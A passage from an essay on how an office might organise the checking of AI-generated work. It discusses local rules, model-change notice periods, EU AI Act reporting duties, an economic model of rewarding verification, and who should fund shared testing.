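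Unlike a farmer, peer groups can change supplier if their employer agrees, which gives the AI company some reason to listen. But their list of known failures describes the old tool, so switching means losing much of what they have learned.

European law protects recognition a little. The EU's AI Act leaves intact employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers (*Recital 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). As amended, it also allows collective agreements that protect workers better (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These rights concern the employer and give nobody a say over the model itself.

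### Who should make the rules?

One option is for colleagues to set their own rules for checking AI output, since they know that a wrong renewal date does more damage than a clumsy sentence. Baggio et al. found that rules suited to local conditions were among the best predictors of success in natural commons.

Local rules may also need less administration. Harré models organisations that gradually adopt whichever rules serve them best, and scores each set of rules by what it achieves minus the costs of monitoring, enforcement, coordination and adaptation. When managers impose a rule, somebody has to watch for violations and punish them. Tit-for-tat, in which each person does what the other did last time, needs no such staff, but members sometimes lose out to a cheat and then have to retaliate. It also spreads slowly, because people have to discover it or learn it from each other, though different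 groups can try different rules in the meantime.

People who want employers or regulators to lead can reply that colleagues cannot make rules about failures they never see, and that their agreements do not bind the AI company. An outside body can pay for a large test or threaten the company with a fine.

Harré's example of a rule imposed from above shows how much deterrence depends on detection. In his prisoner's dilemma, cheating always saves a player one year in jail, but the institution adds λ years for each offence already on the player's record. If λ is 0.4, cheating stops being worthwhile after three recorded offences, when the penalty reaches 1.2 years. Harré assumes that the institution notices every offence. If it noticed only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed ten years to deter cheating, which would take 26 recorded offences, or about 260 actual ones. Tit-for-tat has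 the same weakness, because players can't retaliate against an offence they haven't noticed. Moving a rule up a level therefore helps only if people at that level can detect more offences.

Harré favours combining government incentives, local rules and several partly independent authorities. Separate authorities can experiment, and a company would find it harder to capture all of them than just one. The California pumpers did something similar when they used state engineers' measurements to negotiate cuts in pumping.

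The combined approach has its own problems. Nested layers had the weakest record of the features Cox and colleagues counted, and divided authority can leave people unsure whom to ask. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act (published on EUR-Lex), the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. National authorities supervise most others. If the purchasing office replaced a developer's own chatbot with contract software another firm had built on the same model, a different authority would probably supervise it.

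Harré's four case studies illustrate his theory without testing it. At Amazon, for example, a scheduling algorithm gave workers less than eight hours between shifts while technically complying with company policy. Absenteeism and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the algorithm. Harré points out that workers had no say in the design and no quick way to settle disputes. That may well have mattered, but he doesn't compare the algorithm with a similar one that workers helped to design. None of the four cases is a group that followed Ostrom's principles and failed. Harré also claims that trading firms with open oversight have fewer sudden crashes, but he supports this by quoting a proposal for stricter regulation, not by comparing firms.

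For the purchasing office, combining the levels still seems most sensible, because each has information or resources the others lack. The colleagues know which errors matter, only the AI company knows when it has changed the model, and thorough testing takes more hours than ten people can spare.

### Notice of changes and fixed versions

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Its preview models may get as little as two weeks, and it may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models.

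These promises cover models that customers use through an API, which lets other software connect to a model. Both companies email customers before retiring a model those customers are using. If the office's tool comes from a software firm that builds on one of these models, that firm gets the email and may not pass it on. Colleagues who type into an ordinary chat window can't count on the same notice.

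A fixed version of the model would keep the office's list of known failures valid for longer. Tianpan.co (2026) warns that a model name without a date can switch to the newest version without notice, and advises developers to specify a dated version. The employer could ask its software supplier to do this and to announce any change. The model's behaviour could still vary, since the faults behind the 2025 complaints about Claude arose in Anthropic's servers.

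Notice of a model change is useful only if the group can retest the tool in time. Suppose a colleague has spent ten hours looking up the correct renewal dates in fifty contracts, at 12 minutes each. If she keeps those dates, she can ask the new model the same fifty questions and compare the answers in perhaps an hour.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch. Yet in June 2026 it scheduled its own service for running such tests to shut down on 30 November, and referred customers to another product. A group is therefore safer keeping its test questions and correct answers in its own files than in the supplier's system.

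### Error rates by task and independent tests

If the colleagues knew how often a tool got renewal dates wrong, they could decide on their first day with it what to check. Companies usually publish scores on general benchmarks, which are little help in judging a tool's accuracy on one office's contracts. Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. That category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a tool that summarises suppliers' contracts probably falls outside it.

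Those rules are also late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by then, on how providers manage quality.

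Independent tests can cover ordinary tasks sooner, as non-profits showed with voters' questions, but the results go out of date quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. If a tester had published error rates six months into that year, users would have had only six months to use them. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models public again.

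A public body could shorten the delay by arranging for testers to try a new model before customers have to switch to it. It could then publish the results for each task, with the general type of question, the number of answers and the model version. The colleagues would still need to do some checks of their own, because their contracts may be harder than the testers' examples.

### Incident records and replies to users

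A shared record of incidents could help one office avoid repeating another's mistake, such as a wrong renewal date. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a much narrower reporting requirement. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

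Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) confirm that the EU AI Act creates no duty to report incidents that aren't serious. The law firm Freshfields lists four outcomes that make an incident serious, the first of which is death or serious harm to a person. A wrong date in a supplier's letter would hardly ever qualify. Reports go to authorities, and Article 73 gives other users no right to read them.

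Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to tell the AI Office about serious incidents. Under a voluntary code described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they also agree to track incidents and correct the causes. That should help with major failures, but offices would have to pool their own reports of everyday errors, perhaps through a trade association, with the suppliers' names removed. Each report would need to include the task, the model version and the number of answers checked.

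Users who report a fault also need a reply. If the company confirmed that renewal dates had become less accurate on a certain day, the colleagues would know which letters to reread. If it told them it had fixed the fault, they could retest and perhaps check less. The AI Act does not appear to give ordinary users a right to a reply. The closest provision is for regulators. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office should say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't.

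No company could investigate every complaint from millions of people. A workable duty might cover only reports that include the prompt, the AI version and a document showing the right answer. The company would have to reply within a fixed time that it had reproduced the fault, could not reproduce it or did not intend to fix it. Even a refusal to fix the fault would be useful, because the colleagues would know to keep checking for it.

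### What happens when an employer rewards checking

Employers, unlike AI companies, can give staff a reason to spend time checking AI output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI and accept the result, or hand it to AI and check the result. In the model, the employee picks whichever option gives the best balance of success and effort. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the effort, so the employee's best choice may be bad for the employer.

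In the main numerical example, people succeed 75 per cent of the time by hand and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to the employee and 14 to the employer, while failure costs them 6 and 12. Using the AI takes no effort. An employee who puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking finds this share of the AI's errors:

1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*)

Here α (alpha) is the employee's skill at checking. Anyone who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

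Suppose a task takes 2 units of effort by hand. Doing it by hand is worth 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2 = 2.5 to the employee, while accepting the AI's answer is worth 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1. An employee who is poor at checking will therefore accept the AI's answer, even if they are neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI, and the task's value to the employer will fall from 6.9 to 4.9.

Now suppose the employer can see how much effort people put into checking AI output and pays up to 0.2 for it. The table uses Huang and colleagues' equations to show the value of four employees' work to the employer, after subtracting the reward.

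| Effort by hand; errors found with full checking effort | Before AI | With AI, no reward | With AI and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units; 17% | 6.9 | 4.9 (accepts unchecked) | 4.9 (accepts unchecked) |
| 2 units; 23% | 6.9 | 4.9 (accepts unchecked) | 5.2 (checks a little) |
| 2 units; 50% | 6.9 | 7.5 (checks) | 7.6 (checks more) |
| 1.25 units; 31% | 7.1 | 7.1 (works by hand) | 6.2 (uses AI and checks) |

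The reward has no effect on the weakest checker. It leads the second employee to check, but so lightly that they catch only about 5 per cent of the AI's errors, and the work is still worth less than it was before AI. The third employee would have checked without the reward.

The fourth employee's work gets worse. This person was quick enough to do the task by hand, but the employer pays only for checking AI output, so it now makes sense to use the AI and check it rather badly. Paying the same 0.2 for work done by hand would prevent that. Over the full range of skills, Huang and colleagues find that the reward leads more people to check and reduces the number whose work AI makes worse.

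A more accurate AI can also leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, an employee who can't spot errors and who spends 1 unit of effort doing the task by hand will switch to accepting the AI's answers. The employer's value then falls from 7.2 to 6.2, because the AI is still less reliable than the employee's own work.

For weak checkers, training may therefore work better than a bonus. Huang and colleagues find that it usually costs less to reach the employer's standard by improving people's checking than by making them faster at doing the work by hand, provided that equal improvements in each cost the same. In the purchasing office, training could mean showing people where to look in a contract for renewal terms that are easy to miss.

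The model has not been properly tested. Huang and colleagues used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how an employer might estimate the model's parameters. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone got 14 right. The sample is far too small to show that AI made the clinician worse, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not as a validation.

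An employer would also struggle to see the effort rewarded in the model. If each letter names a contract page, the manager knows that somebody wrote down a page number and perhaps opened the contract, but it is much harder to tell whether they compared the dates carefully. Giving everyone an hour a week for random checks would avoid paying people just to write down page numbers, though some would waste the hour.

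### Who pays for the means of checking?

Many of the resources needed for checking are useful to far more people than the office that pays for them. Suppose measuring how a tool handles one kind of contract question takes 600 checks, or 120 hours, and the results would save each of thirty offices ten hours. No office would spend 120 hours to save ten, even though the thirty together would save 300.

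Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this argument for the whole economy. They expect that as AI makes work cheaper to produce, people's capacity to check it will become the main constraint. A company that uses unchecked output benefits immediately, while much of the cost comes later or falls on others. Tests, checking tools and records of rare failures benefit people who did not pay for them, so markets provide too few. Firms also keep their records private, so other firms repeat the same errors.

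They want governments to fund certified data sets, registries of outcomes in each sector and independent testers, and to require common formats for reporting incidents and audits in critical sectors. A public set of contracts with correct answers, and a record of how each model had done on them, would be useful to the purchasing office.

A private tester could instead sell the results to the thirty offices, each paying the price of five hours' work, which would cover the 120 hours and leave everyone better off. So the argument for public funding is weaker where charging subscribers is easy, and stronger for small offices that can't pay and for failures so rare that a record of them becomes useful only when nearly everyone contributes.

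Catalini and colleagues also advise firms to build private records of failures as a competitive advantage, and investors to buy into them. If firms take this advice, those with the best records will have the most to lose from the public registries the paper also recommends. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much checking the market fails to provide. The testers would also have to keep some of a public test's questions secret from developers.

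### How outside help can backfire

Measures meant to help users can also give them more work. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system may have to take on the provider's reporting duties if it can't reach the provider. Freshfields notes that this includes cases where the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The rule makes sense in an emergency because someone has to report the problem, but the organisation then has to explain a system it did not build.

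Catalini and colleagues want firms that deploy AI to bear the expected cost of the harm, for example through compulsory insurance. An employer facing that cost for everyday errors might pay for more checking, but it might also blame the colleague who signed the letter, even if it gave her no time to open the contract. The AI company, meanwhile, could rely on thousands of free error reports instead of doing its own testing. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The colleague would answer for skipping an agreed check, the employer for not allowing time for it, and the AI company for undisclosed changes and faults it already knows about.

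Peer monitoring can easily become surveillance. The reward in Huang and colleagues' model requires the employer to see each person's effort, and a manager with that record may use it in a dispute about pay. People would then have good reason to hide mistakes. If the employer used AI to score how carefully people check, the AI Act would probably treat that system as high-risk. From December 2027, the employer would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Austrian regulator RTR adds that people can ask for an explanation when a decision based on such a system seriously affects them. An ordinary spreadsheet with the same names and totals would not trigger those rights. It would be safer for colleagues to keep the names to themselves and give their manager only the error rates, which are enough to decide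 how much checking time to fund.

Official rules can also displace norms that work. In the Colombian forest experiment, people who could talk to one another restrained themselves more than people under a weakly enforced limit. An order to check every AI answer could have a similar effect. At 12 minutes each, 200 answers would take one person 40 hours. Colleagues who couldn't spare that time would start recording checks they had not done, and others could no longer trust the record.

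Training requirements pose a smaller version of the same risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that organisations that provide or use AI must still take measures to help their staff understand it. An employer might buy an online course and cancel the meeting where colleagues compare errors. The employer could instead count that meeting as training, let the group propose which tasks need checking, and ask it to revise the list whenever the supplier changes the model.
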